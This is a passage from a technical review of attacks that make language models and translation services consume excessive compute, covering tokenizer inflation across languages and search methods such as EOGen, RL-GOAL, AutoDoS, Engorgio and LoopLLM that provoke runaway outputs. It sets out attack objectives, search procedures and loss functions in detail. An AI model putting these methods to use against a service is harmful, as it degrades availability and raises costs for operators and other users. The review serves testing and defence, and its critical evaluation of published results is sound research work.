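Shumailov and colleagues tested a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Translator. They ran the search four times on 50-character inputs, each time with a pool of 500 and 50 rounds, using response time as the score. All four runs found slow inputs. The slowest took about 6 seconds, against a reported baseline of 1 millisecond, which gives the paper's headline factor of 6,000. They sent about 200,000 requests, one at a time, and informed Microsoft.

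The main cause was almost certainly longer output, because some translations ran to thousands of characters and 50 characters of input cannot produce enough tokens to explain such a delay. The 6-second responses are a more useful result than the factor of 6,000, which depends on a doubtful baseline of 1 millisecond. The researchers' own translators needed 50 to 250 milliseconds for natural text on a graphics processor, without any network delay. The researchers suspected that Azure cached earlier results, and if the baseline translations came from a cache, the 1 millisecond was only the lookup time. With a baseline of 50 milliseconds, the factor would be 120, which is closer to the growth in output.

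### The same text in different languages

Ordinary text can also split into many tokens. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that translations of the same text could differ up to 15-fold in token count. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran ChatGPT's tokenizer on parallel sentences in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* and found that Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script.

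One cause is the tokenizer's training text. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of French and English. With no French in the mixture, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Adding more French reduced French token counts only slightly and increased English ones. The writing system also matters. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on the same content in each script, and the token counts still differed.

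Serval also measured current tokenizers on professional translations of 123 English news documents. The table shows the token count relative to the English original.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
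| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The choice of tokenizer now matters as much as the language. Mistral's has the lowest ratio for French and by far the highest for Khmer. The Hindi figures are fairly reliable, since Churchill and Skiena got 1.59 for OpenAI's tokenizer on other sentences, and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports 2.81 for DeepSeek-V3. For Bengali questions about Python code, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a ratio of 1.56 with OpenAI's tokenizer but 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Newer vocabularies have not helped every language equally. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights takes 10 times as many tokens in Amharic as in English with OpenAI's 2023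 tokenizer, and 6.8 times as many with o200k. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) finds that Qwen3.5 improves on Qwen3 for several languages, but the gap for non-Latin scripts remains.

These ratios compare languages within one tokenizer, so they can mislead when used to compare models. Serval's ratio for French is 1.45 on the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 5 models and 1.31 on Mistral's, a difference of 11%. The same French text has about 122,000 tokens on Claude and 71,000 on Mistral. The ratios differ much less than the counts because Claude's tokenizer also splits English more finely. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* therefore also divides all counts by a single tokenizer's English count.

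### What extra input tokens cost

Delavande and colleagues timed Llama 3.1-8B, whose tokenizer produces 2.63 times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same text in English. An English prompt of 500 tokens with a 250-token answer would become about 1,315 and 658 tokens in Hindi. Prefill would then take about 0.45 seconds instead of 0.18, and decoding about 17 seconds instead of 6.5. Most of the added delay comes from generating the answer, which also splits into more tokens in Hindi.

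An input token takes less server time than an output token because prefill processes input tokens in parallel. Commercial services also usually charge less for input tokens. The difference in server time is smaller on a busy server than in this example, because each decoding step then reads the weights once for a whole batch of requests.

Long inputs are different because, according to Serval, attention work during prefill grows with the square of the token count, so token ratios of 1.36 to 1.58 mean 1.85 to 2.5 times as much attention work. Every token also takes up space in the key-value cache until the request ends. Llama 3.1-8B stores 65,536 numbers per token, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes each, so the 815 extra prompt tokens in the Hindi example take up about 107 megabytes. Extra tokens also leave less room in the context window. Roy and colleagues calculate that, even with OpenAI's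 tokenizer, a 128,000-token window holds only as much content in Bengali as 82,000 tokens hold in English.

Price can rise faster than the token count. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges 2 dollars per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and 4 dollars for longer prompts. Serval simulated a conversation that adds 5,000 English tokens per turn and resends the whole history each time. If French takes 1.41 times as many tokens, the French version reaches the higher price at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French request costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. Retrieved documents and tool output can also fill a prompt.

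### Testing for input growth

Testing the input side takes little compute because it requires only the tokenizer and produces the same token count every time. Testers can run open tokenizers locally. For Claude, Serval used Anthropic's free token-counting service and subtracted the 7 tokens that the service adds to each message.

The basic measure is tokens per character, which the tester compares with ordinary text of the same kind. A single baseline for all text would not work. Roberts and colleagues found that, for most tokenizers, a token covers nearly ten times as many characters in essays or code as in emoji. A suite could include the following texts:

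| Test text | What to vary | Problem it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sentences | Every supported language and script | High token counts for the same content |
| Ordinary prose | Share of randomly replaced characters | Growth from typing errors |
| Accented text | Composed and decomposed Unicode | Different counts for text that looks identical |
| Emoji and rare characters | Characters missing from the vocabulary | Several tokens per character |
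| Numbers and identifiers | Length, grouping and separators | Nearly one token per digit or letter |
| Code, tables and web pages | Indentation and markup | Growth from formatting |

Comparing parallel sentences requires total token counts as well as tokens per character. Serval's French translations have 18% more characters than the English originals, and tokens per character would leave out the increase due to this extra length. For Chinese, the ratio would overstate the increase, because each character carries more meaning.

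Unicode allows an accented letter to be one character or a plain letter followed by separate accent marks. This may explain why two studies disagree about Vietnamese on OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, where Câmara reports a ratio of 3.56 and Churchill and Skiena report 1.50. Câmara's figure for Qwen 2.5, whose tokenizer combines letters and accents before splitting the text, is only 1.47. Câmara's Vietnamese source may therefore have used separate accent marks, which the other tokenizers would have counted individually.

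A low token count can also be an error. Câmara warns that a tokenizer without byte fallback may replace a long stretch of unfamiliar text with a single "unknown" token. This probably explains why Churchill and Skiena found that Google's T5 needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. They suggest that its vocabulary contains many Chinese characters, but they count only 10 three-byte characters in it, and common Chinese characters have three bytes each. A tester can catch this error by converting the tokens back into text and comparing it with the original.

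The suite should also test the longest input that a service accepts. When Shumailov and colleagues ran their experiment, Azure's limit was 10,000 characters. Ordinary English text of that length is about 2,500 tokens, but a byte-level tokenizer could produce 10,000 tokens from unusual strings of English letters and punctuation, or 40,000 from four-byte characters. A limit in tokens avoids this uncertainty but lets users of Khmer or Amharic submit much less content. The suite's saved token counts are also useful later, when a new model version comes with a different tokenizer.

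## Searching by queries alone

Counting input tokens requires only a tokenizer, but a tester looking for inputs that lengthen the output has to run the model. In white-box testing, the tester has access to the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each input token would change the probability of the end token. Someone testing a commercial service usually sees only the returned text, the response time and a token count. In black-box testing, the tester sends an input, measures the output and uses the result to choose the next input. The search for sponge examples already worked this way when it scored inputs by response time.

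### Deleting one token at a time

LLMEffiChecker has a mode for each situation. The white-box mode uses gradients to choose the token to edit and, when it swaps whole tokens, the replacement as well. In the black-box mode, Feng and colleagues use a simple experiment instead:

1. Run the seed input and record its output length, *O*.
2. Delete one token from the seed, run the rest and record the new length, *O*ᵢ. Repeat this for every token.
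3. Choose the token for which |*O*ᵢ − *O*| is largest.
4. Make a set of candidates by editing that token. If the edit replaces the whole token, the replacement is a random one from the vocabulary.
5. Run all the candidates and keep the one with the longest output.

For a 20-token sentence, choosing which token to edit takes 21 queries (one for the full sentence and 20 for the deletions), and testing each candidate takes one more. With 50 candidates, the first edit takes 71 queries. Each later edit takes 70, because the tool has already measured the output length of the sentence it selected. The number of deletions grows with the seed's length, so a 2,000-token prompt would take 2,001 queries to choose the first token to edit.

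Feng and colleagues describe this method as "causal inference-based" and relate it to delta debugging, which shrinks an input that makes a program fail by removing parts of it. The method is causal in the narrow sense that it removes one token and leaves the others unchanged, so with greedy decoding or beam search, any difference in length is an effect of the deletion. Every leave-one-out test is causal in this sense, and the only calculation here is the subtraction in step 3.

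The tool chooses a token by measuring the effect of deleting it, but then misspells or replaces it, which may have a different effect. The rule also ignores whether a deletion makes the output longer or shorter. Suppose the seed's output has 30 tokens, deleting one word cuts it to 5, and deleting another raises it to 50. The rule picks the first word because a change of 25 is larger than a change of 20, although only the second deletion made the output longer. With sampling, the largest of 20 differences could also be due to chance.

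The black-box mode still does about as well as the white-box mode. The table shows the average increase in decoding steps after one edit.

| Model | Character, white-box | Character, black-box | Token, white-box | Token, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 564% | 908% | 2,698% | 2,557% |
| AllenAI | 35% | 32% | 25% | 71% |
| T5 | 169% | 232% | 307% | 319% |
| UNICAMP | 258% | 489% | 604% | 503% |
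| FairSeq | 23% | 33% | 34% | 42% |
| MarianMT | 54% | 66% | 232% | 223% |
| Flan-T5 | 328% | 422% | 1,210% | 1,242% |
| LaMini-GPT | 323% | 141% | 369% | 242% |
| CodeGen | 110% | 148% | 182% | 118% |

The black-box mode produces the larger increase on seven of the nine models with character edits, and on four each with token edits and grammatical word substitutions. It does clearly worse on LaMini-GPT with all three kinds of edit.

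Feng and colleagues take the character results as a sign that deletion finds the critical tokens. But the choice of token may matter less than they assume, since both modes run many candidates and keep the longest output. In the token columns, random replacements do nearly as well as replacements chosen by gradient, which also suggests that the choice matters less. Editing random positions with the same number of queries would help decide between the two explanations. Feng and colleagues say that random mutation is often ineffective, but they compare their tool only with the four correctness-testing tools, which don't select for length. One of those tools still raised LaMini-GPT's step count by 154%, more than the black-box character search did.

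The black-box and white-box modes take similar amounts of time. For one edit, the paper's summary gives averages of 10.05 seconds (character), 22.45 (token) and 18.92 (word) in the black-box mode, and 17.01, 16.19 and 18.81 in the white-box mode. The white-box figure for tokens conflicts with the paper's own table, in which the nine models average 24.7 seconds, almost the same as the black-box average of 24.8. (The averages printed in the tables are slightly too low because they include the number of edits as if it were a tenth model.) Gradients replace 20 deletion runs but save little time, presumably because most of the time goes to running the candidates, including the slow ones, which both modes must do.

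### Evolving a prompt from random words

LLMEffiChecker needs an ordinary sentence to start from. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EOGen, a search that builds a prompt of three to seven tokens from scratch. EOGen uses only vocabulary entries that are English words, so the tester has to know the model's tokenizer.

EOGen is a genetic search, like the one that found the sponge examples, but with a pool of only 20 prompts. In each generation it runs all 20, keeps the best 10 and combines them into 10 new ones. Each token in the new prompts has a 5% chance of being swapped for a random word. A full search has 500 generations and takes 10,000 queries, but it tests at most 5,010 different prompts because it reruns the survivors in every generation. The reruns are useful because the model samples its output, so a prompt may have produced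 a long output by luck.

The score of a prompt is

*R* = *L* − 2ℓ − 5(*B* − *i*)

where *L* is the output length, ℓ the prompt length, *B* the maximum number of output tokens and *i* the position of the end token. If no end token appears, the last term is zero.

With a budget of 4,096 tokens, a five-token prompt scores 4,096 − 10 = 4,086 if the model never stops. If it stops at token 200, the score is 200 − 10 − 5 × 3,896 = −19,290. Each further token the model generates before stopping adds six points, so the score becomes positive only after token 3,415, or 83% of the budget. In the experiments, the budget was four times the model's context window. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with a window of 4,096 tokens, therefore had a budget of 16,384 tokens, and the two scores would be 16,374 and −80,730.

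The penalty on prompt length is small by comparison. It lowers the score of a seven-token prompt by only eight points relative to a three-token one, so it mostly breaks ties between prompts that both reach the cap. Manu and colleagues nevertheless credit it with stabilising the search. On Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, the average over-generation factor (output length divided by context window) was 0.47 with the penalty and 0.36 without it. But the search without the penalty ran for 101 generations instead of 500, which is a more likely reason for the difference.

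#### EOGen and its controls

Manu and colleagues ran each saved prompt ten more times and compared the results with those of prompts that needed no search. The "2×" columns show the share of outputs at least twice as long as the context window.

| Prompt | Phi-3, average factor | Phi-3, 2× | LLaMA-2, average factor | LLaMA-2, 2× | DeepSeek-Coder, average factor | DeepSeek-Coder, 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
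| EOGen | 1.39 | 25.2% | 0.47 | 4.5% | 0.49 | 7.7% |
| EOGen words after an instruction | 0.74 | 8.2% | 0.58 | 3.2% | 0.59 | 6.8% |
| Request for endless text | 0.96 | 9.4% | 0.40 | 2.1% | 0.19 | 0.9% |
| Repetition, counting and similar requests | 0.54 | 3.8% | 0.32 | 0.9% | 0.27 | 1.6% |
| Three to seven random words | 0.51 | 5.2% | 0.42 | 4.6% | 0.50 | 5.8% |
| Ordinary instruction | 0.27 | 1.0% | 0.23 | 0.2% | 0.24 | 1.2% |

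The paper states that EOGen beats all the baselines on every model, but its table supports this only for Phi-3. On LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek-Coder, the evolved prompts do about as well as random words.

During a search, the software archives every prompt whose output exceeds 8,192 tokens, twice LLaMA-2's window. The 863 prompts tested on LLaMA-2 probably came from this archive, in which case each had exceeded that length at least once. In new runs they did so only 4.5% of the time, no more often than random words. The search on LLaMA-2 therefore seems to have mostly collected prompts that had produced a long output by chance, while the search on Phi-3 found words that do make long outputs more likely.

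Random words probably work so well because LLaMA-2-7B and this version of DeepSeek-Coder are base models, which continue a text instead of answering a request. Five unrelated words give little indication of where the text should end. Phi-3 is a chat model, but EOGen passes it the words without the markers that normally surround a user's message. The results may not apply to chat services, which add those markers to every request.

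Many services end a request when the context window is full, so the relevant figure for them is the share of outputs that fill it. On Phi-3, 52.1% of outputs filled the window with EOGen, 33.3% with the request for endless text and 13.9% with random words.

The longest response times do not distinguish the methods. On Phi-3, they all fall between 323 and 334 seconds because each kind of prompt sometimes reached the cap. The medians are more informative, at 78 seconds for EOGen, 14 for random words and 9 for ordinary instructions.

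Manu and colleagues also tested whether restricting the search to English words helps. When they let EOGen use almost the whole vocabulary on LLaMA-2, the average factor rose from 0.47 to 0.59, and the share of outputs that filled the window rose from 17.4% to 29.3%. The share that reached twice the window fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. They concluded that lifting the restriction weakened EOGen substantially, but only the last of these results supports that. The comparison is also weak because the unrestricted search had only 200 generations.

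### Training a network to write the prefix

Manu and colleagues' other method, RL-GOAL, trains a small neural network to write prefixes that make the model under test produce an output of a given length. The network is a two-layer transformer that reads the target length and the prefix so far, then chooses the next token. After at most 64 tokens, the program gives the prefix to the model under test and measures the output's length. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the network so that choices that led to long outputs become more probable. The model under test does not change.

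The reward depends mainly on the ratio of the output length to the target. An output shorter than half the target receives a penalty, and a longer one receives a bonus that grows until the output reaches the target. The program treats every target below 8,192 tokens as 8,192. To save time, it limits outputs to 2,048 tokens at first and raises the limit by 2,048 after every 5,000 attempts. An output in the first 5,000 attempts can therefore reach at most a quarter of the target, so it always receives a penalty, though longer outputs receive smaller ones. The limit reaches its final value of 16,384 tokens after 35,000 attempts.

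Manu and colleagues trained the network on LLaMA-2-7B and tested it on four models, with 1,000 runs each. The control was the same base prompt without the network's prefix.

| Model | Average output, no prefix | Average output, RL-GOAL | Ratio | 2× window, no prefix | 2× window, RL-GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
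| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 | 7.8% | 64.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 | 10.9% | 13.6% |

RL-GOAL's average over-generation factor on Phi-3 is 2.70, compared with 1.39 for EOGen, and 64.3% of its outputs reach twice the window, compared with 25.2%. Part of this gap may come from the test conditions. RL-GOAL's prefixes can be 64 tokens long, while EOGen's prompts have at most seven. The decoding settings also differ, since the model sampled from its whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1 for EOGen, while for RL-GOAL the temperature was 0.9, the model ignored the least probable tokens, and a small penalty discouraged repetition. Each method beat its own control. EOGen reached twice the window about five times as often as random words, and RL-GOAL did so about eight times as often as no prefix.

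The paper calls LLaMA-2-13B-chat comparatively robust because none of its outputs reached the cap, which was four times the window. But the share of outputs that filled the window rose from 0.5% to 35.2%. The average output grew by a factor of 5.6, the same as on LLaMA-2-7B, and the average response time rose from 9 to 52.5 seconds. The model's ordinary answers are short, so even a large relative increase leaves most outputs far below the cap. The growth factor is a better measure of the extra work a service would have to do than the share of outputs at the cap.

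In another control, Manu and colleagues replaced the trained network with one that picks tokens at random. On LLaMA-2-7B, random tokens raised the average output from 1,477 tokens to 3,708, and the share of outputs that filled the window from 12.8% to 64.2%. The trained network reached 88.2%. On a service that stops at the window, random prefixes would therefore achieve nearly three quarters of the trained network's success rate without any training. Training made a much larger difference to the share of outputs at least twice as long as the window, which was 3.4% with random tokens and 36.0% with the trained network.

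### What AutoDoS measured

The models in these experiments are small and ran on the researchers' own machines. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoDoS, a method that also targets larger commercial models. AutoDoS uses other language models to write and revise a prompt, and needs access only to the target's replies. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 11 models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

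AutoDoS produced longer outputs than five fixed prompts from earlier work, which ask for things like repetition, counting or long texts. It reached the output limit on all three models tested, which was 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o-mini and 8,192 for both a Qwen and a Ministral model. The best fixed prompt averaged 3,395 tokens on GPT-4o-mini, 6,578 on Qwen and 4,938 on Ministral, so AutoDoS's outputs were 1.2 to 4.8 times as long. No fixed prompt did well on all three models. The counting prompt was the best on Qwen and Ministral but produced only 112 tokens on GPT-4o-mini.

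The paper's best-known figure, a slowdown of more than 250 times, comes from Ministral, where the response time rose from 0.59 to 147 seconds. On a Llama model it rose from 1.43 to 148 seconds, a factor of 104. The slow responses took about the same time on both models, so Ministral's larger factor is due entirely to its faster ordinary replies. The factors for Qwen and Gemma were 106 and 20. Zhang and colleagues also report throughput, but those figures are one divided by the response time and don't measure how a server performs when it handles many requests at once. Their server simulation partly addresses this. In it, AutoDoS requests used more than 16 times as much graphics memory as normal ones.

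AutoDoS prompts ask for a great deal of text, so a model that produces these long outputs is following instructions, unlike one that produces a runaway translation. The results are therefore better evidence of how much output a service allows per request than of a fault in how the model stops.

### Access, queries, readability and transfer

| Method | What the tester needs | Queries to the tested model | Resulting input | Other models |
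|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMEffiChecker, black-box | Output length, and a vocabulary for token edits | 21 plus one per candidate, for one edit to a 20-token sentence | Ordinary sentence with one to three edits | Separate search for each model |
| EOGen | Tokenizer, output tokens, a high cap | About 10,000 | Three to seven unrelated words | Separate search for each model |
| RL-GOAL | Tokenizer, output tokens, a high cap | At least 35,000 for training, then one per prefix | Up to 64 tokens, often unnatural | Trained on one, tested on three others |
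| AutoDoS | Replies only | One per revision of the prompt | Long, readable request | One prompt for several models |

EOGen requires even more computation relative to LLMEffiChecker than the query counts suggest. The 71 queries in the earlier example would produce about 36,000 tokens even if they all ran to a cap of 512. On Phi-3, random words produce about 2,100 tokens per query and the final EOGen prompts about 5,700, so a search of 10,000 queries would generate between 21 and 57 million tokens. At the response times that Manu and colleagues measured, this search would take 100 to 300 hours on one processor running one query at a time. On a commercial service, the tester would pay for all those tokens and probably run into rate limits.

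LLMEffiChecker's inputs are the closest to ordinary text, although not all of them make sense. In one example, a sentence about women over 55 becomes one about "structures" or "research" over 55. A character edit to the same sentence turns "over" into "Gover", which could pass for a typing error. EOGen's word filter makes parts of its prompts recognisable, but the prompts are still meaningless, and Manu and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts may be easier to detect. Readability is also a problem for searches on reasoning models. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which uses a genetic search on these models, notes that prompts from ThinkTrap, an earlier black-box method, are hard to read.

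RL-GOAL provides the clearest evidence on transfer. Prefixes learned on LLaMA-2-7B lengthened the average output of all three other models, though least on Pythia. On Pythia, the share of outputs that filled the window rose from 20.8% to 72.9%, while the share that ran to the cap fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues claim strong transfer across at least 11 models, which is plausible for requests in plain language because they don't depend on the peculiarities of one tokenizer.

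#### The same budget spent at random

Random words are a strong baseline for finding a single long output. On Phi-3, their outputs reach twice the window in 5.2% of runs, so a tester would need about 19 queries on average to see one. The average is 22 queries for LLaMA-2 and 17 for DeepSeek-Coder. Ordinary instructions would take about 100 queries on Phi-3 and 500 on LLaMA-2.

A search is worth running only if it finds inputs that repeatedly cause long outputs. Manu and colleagues report that most runs without an end token came from a small share of the EOGen prompts, so the best prompts are considerably more reliable than the average suggests. But their test favours EOGen because it compares prompts selected from 10,000 queries with 100 unselected random prompts. The random prompts also had fewer test runs (3,400, against 8,710 for EOGen on Phi-3). A fairer test would try 5,000 random prompts,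 rerun the ones with the longest outputs, and compare the best few hundred with EOGen's prompts.

None of these searches can show that a model is safe. Gu and colleagues use "worst case" only for a maximum that someone has proved or established by checking every possibility, and most studies only find inputs that require a lot of computation. When an output reaches the cap, the search has found the maximum number of decoding steps, because no input can take more steps under the same cap. If a search finds no such output, the tester knows only that this method did not find one with that number of queries.

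## Suppressed end tokens and repetition loops in chat models

A chat model's output runs to the length cap when the model fails to produce an end token, which can happen in two ways. The end token may stay improbable at every step, so the model keeps writing, possibly without repeating itself. Or the model may enter a repetition loop, in which each repetition makes the next more likely. The two can occur together because the end token is also improbable inside a loop. A simple program can detect a loop from the text, but endless varied text is harder to detect because it looks like an ordinary long answer.

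### Decoding that need not end

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that whether a model trained only on finite texts can produce an endless one depends on the decoding rule. A language model gives every token a probability above zero. If the network's internal values have an upper bound, as they do in common designs, the end token's probability never drops below some positive minimum ξ. When the program draws from the whole vocabulary, the chance that an output is still running after *t* steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)^*t*, which approaches zero as *t* grows. Every output then ends eventually, although a tiny ξ allows very long ones.

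Most programs choose each token from only part of the vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and beam search considers a few. Top-*k* sampling draws from the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. For the proof, Welleck and colleagues constructed a small network that always ranks the end token last. Its probability is never zero, but all of these methods exclude it at every step, so the output never ends.

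The proof shows only that such a model can exist, so the researchers also tested whether real models behave this way. They trained small networks on Wikipedia sentences, gave them the first ten tokens of new sentences and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence. With greedy decoding, 12.35% of continuations from a simple recurrent network and 1.53% from a more advanced one reached that length. None did when tokens were sampled from the whole vocabulary. The researchers then tested a small version of GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, with greedy decoding and a limit of 500 tokens. It reached the limit 37.91% of the time, while human-written continuations rarely did.

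One remedy is to add the end token to the candidates at every step of top-*k* or nucleus sampling. This guarantees that the output ends, but a loop can still run for a long time first. The other remedy is a self-terminating model, in which the end token's probability can only rise. At each step, the model multiplies the probability of continuing by at most 1 − ε, so after *t* steps the end token has a probability of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*. Greedy decoding must choose the end token once this exceeds 50%, which takes at most 69 steps for ε = 0.01, 277 for 0.0025, 693 for 0.001 and 6,932 for 0.0001.

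This is why a few outputs still passed 1,500 tokens at ε = 0.0001, and why Welleck and colleagues needed ε = 0.0025 for GPT-2, which had a limit of 500 tokens. (They write that "higher" values such as 0.001 failed, but 0.001 is lower than 0.0025.) The change reduced GPT-2's non-termination rate to zero, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. A steadily rising end probability fits real text poorly because a text can reasonably stop at the end of one sentence but not in the middle of the next. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) therefore drops the requirement that the probability always rise.

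### How a loop sustains itself

In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of failure, repetition loops. They measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and found that it falls quickly as a text contains more repetitions. Chat models are harder to push into a loop because special markers separate the user's message from the answer. Repetition in the message alone did not lower the entropy of the answer, but a few repetitions in the answer did. Once the repeated tokens were the most probable, their probabilities rose with almost every repetition until they levelled off.

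This reinforcement matters when the program samples. If each token of a loop had a 99% chance of being drawn, the loop would last only 100 tokens on average. To have an even chance of filling 8,192 tokens, it would need a probability of about 99.992% per token. With greedy decoding, the loop continues as long as its next token ranks first, even if the margin is tiny.

### Engorgio

Engorgio is a white-box method that tries to keep the end token improbable. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, faced the problem that a program cannot change a token by a small amount. Their method adjusts a table of weights instead. The table has one row for each position in the prompt and the hoped-for output, and each row is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The method works as follows:

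1. At each position, the program blends the model's internal representations of all tokens according to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the blended text and adds up the end token's probability at all positions. To this it adds a second term, which measures how badly the model predicts the text in the table.
3. It uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the total falls, and repeats this up to 300 times.
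4. It turns the first 32 rows into the prompt by taking their most probable tokens.

The second term is there because the model receives only the prompt and must generate the rest itself, so a long output in the table is useless if the model would never produce it.

Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models. The lengths in this table include the prompt, and the percentages are cap-hit rates.

| Model | Cap | Ordinary prompts | Engorgio | Ratio of lengths |
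|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (base) | 1,024 | 819 (69%) | 1,024 (100%) | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 1,024 | 611 (39%) | 983 (94%) | 1.6 |
| Vicuna-7B (chat) | 1,024 | 313 (0%) | 789 (60%) | 2.5 |
| Koala-7B (chat) | 1,024 | 358 (6%) | 1,024 (100%) | 2.9 |
| Samantha-7B (chat) | 1,024 | 232 (2%) | 944 (89%) | 4.1 |
| Samantha-7B (chat) | 4,096 | 314 (2%) | 3,952 (95%) | 12.6 |

The paper summarises its results as outputs 2 to 13 times longer. The figure of 13 comes from Samantha with the higher output cap. With the lower cap, the same model's outputs were only 4.1 times longer. The figure of 2 excludes base models that often ran to the cap anyway.

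The prompts usually worked less well on related models. Those made for LLaMA-7B reached the cap in 60% of runs on LLaMA-30B, compared with 95% for prompts made for LLaMA-30B itself. On Koala, a chat model built from LLaMA, the LLaMA-7B prompts reached the cap in 21% of runs, compared with 100% for prompts made for Koala. Prompts sometimes transferred much better between two chat models with the same base. Those made for Vicuna reached the cap on Koala in 96% of runs.

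### LoopLLM

LoopLLM, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, aims for a loop instead. It adds 30 tokens to the end of an ordinary question. At first these are a short segment, of either one token or five, repeated until the space is full. The program then replaces tokens one at a time, using gradients to choose candidates, in order to lower

loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log Σⱼ *p*ᵢ(*t*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the output length and *p*ᵢ(*t*ⱼ) is the probability of the segment's *j*th token at output position *i*. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to some token of the segment at every position. The loss has no term for the end token, but any probability the segment's tokens gain must come from other tokens, including the end token.

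Li and colleagues tested 12 open chat models with output caps from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The one-token version succeeded for at least 90% of inputs on seven of them, but for only 46% on StableLM-3B, the lowest rate. In the abstract, they claim to reach over 90% of the maximum output length, "compared to 20% for baselines", but the 20% is a different measure, roughly the share of inputs for which LLMEffiChecker reached the cap. LLMEffiChecker's average output length ranged from 18% to 69% of the cap.

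The definition of success is also generous, since an input counted as a success if at least three of its 16 runs reached the cap. The average output lengths suggest that this low threshold did not inflate the main result much. On Llama-2-13B, for example, outputs averaged 7,439 of a possible 8,192 tokens, so most runs must have come close to the cap.

LoopLLM's suffixes also transferred to commercial models. Suffixes optimised jointly on two Llama 3 models succeeded for 43% of inputs on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 3% and 2% for LLMEffiChecker. These tests capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, so they do not show how much longer the outputs would have run.

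### Why the two papers disagree about Engorgio

Dong and colleagues report that Engorgio reached the length cap in 60% to 100% of runs on chat models. Li and colleagues found that it succeeded for only 1% to 10% of inputs, even though they used a generous definition of success.

| | Dong and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models | Seven from 2023 | Twelve, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 |
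| Caps | 1,024 and 4,096 | 1,024 to 8,192 |
| User's message | 32 optimised tokens | Ordinary question plus an optimised suffix |
| Measure | Runs that reach the cap | Inputs with at least 3 of 16 runs at the cap |
| Engorgio's result | 60–100% | 1–10% |

Li and colleagues suspect that the chat format, which puts markers between message and answer, explains the gap. When they removed the markers, Engorgio succeeded for 82% of inputs on GLM4-9B and 74% on Llama-2-7B, but ordinary inputs also succeeded 54% and 26% of the time. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues also put their prompts into each chat model's own format.

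Temperature is a more likely cause. The main results for chat models match the results Dong and colleagues list for a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling almost greedy. At 0.7, the cap-hit rate fell from 98% to 33% on StableLM and from 90% to 24% on Samantha. On Alpaca, another chat model built from LLaMA, it was 92% in the main results and 8% at 0.7.

The ordinary question probably matters as well, since it gives the model something to answer and a natural place to stop. Both papers tested a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. Engorgio reached the cap in 60% of runs when its prompt was the whole message, but succeeded for only 1% of inputs when a question came first. The two papers also used different caps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the question.

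Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found only modest effects in *Chatter Attack*, where they tested Engorgio on three newer models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Outputs grew by factors of 1.3, 1.5 and 3.4. Both groups that found modest effects were promoting a competing method and had little reason to tune Engorgio carefully. Even so, the evidence for Engorgio's near-perfect results is limited to older models and, for chat models, to a very low temperature.

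### Chatter Attack

Miao and colleagues study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer. Their method puts 20 optimised tokens in front of a question. One part of its objective makes the model begin with a short phrase of doubt. Another makes later text, especially after words such as "wait", attend to that phrase. The last part keeps the model uncertain about each next token (high entropy), whereas LoopLLM aims for low entropy.

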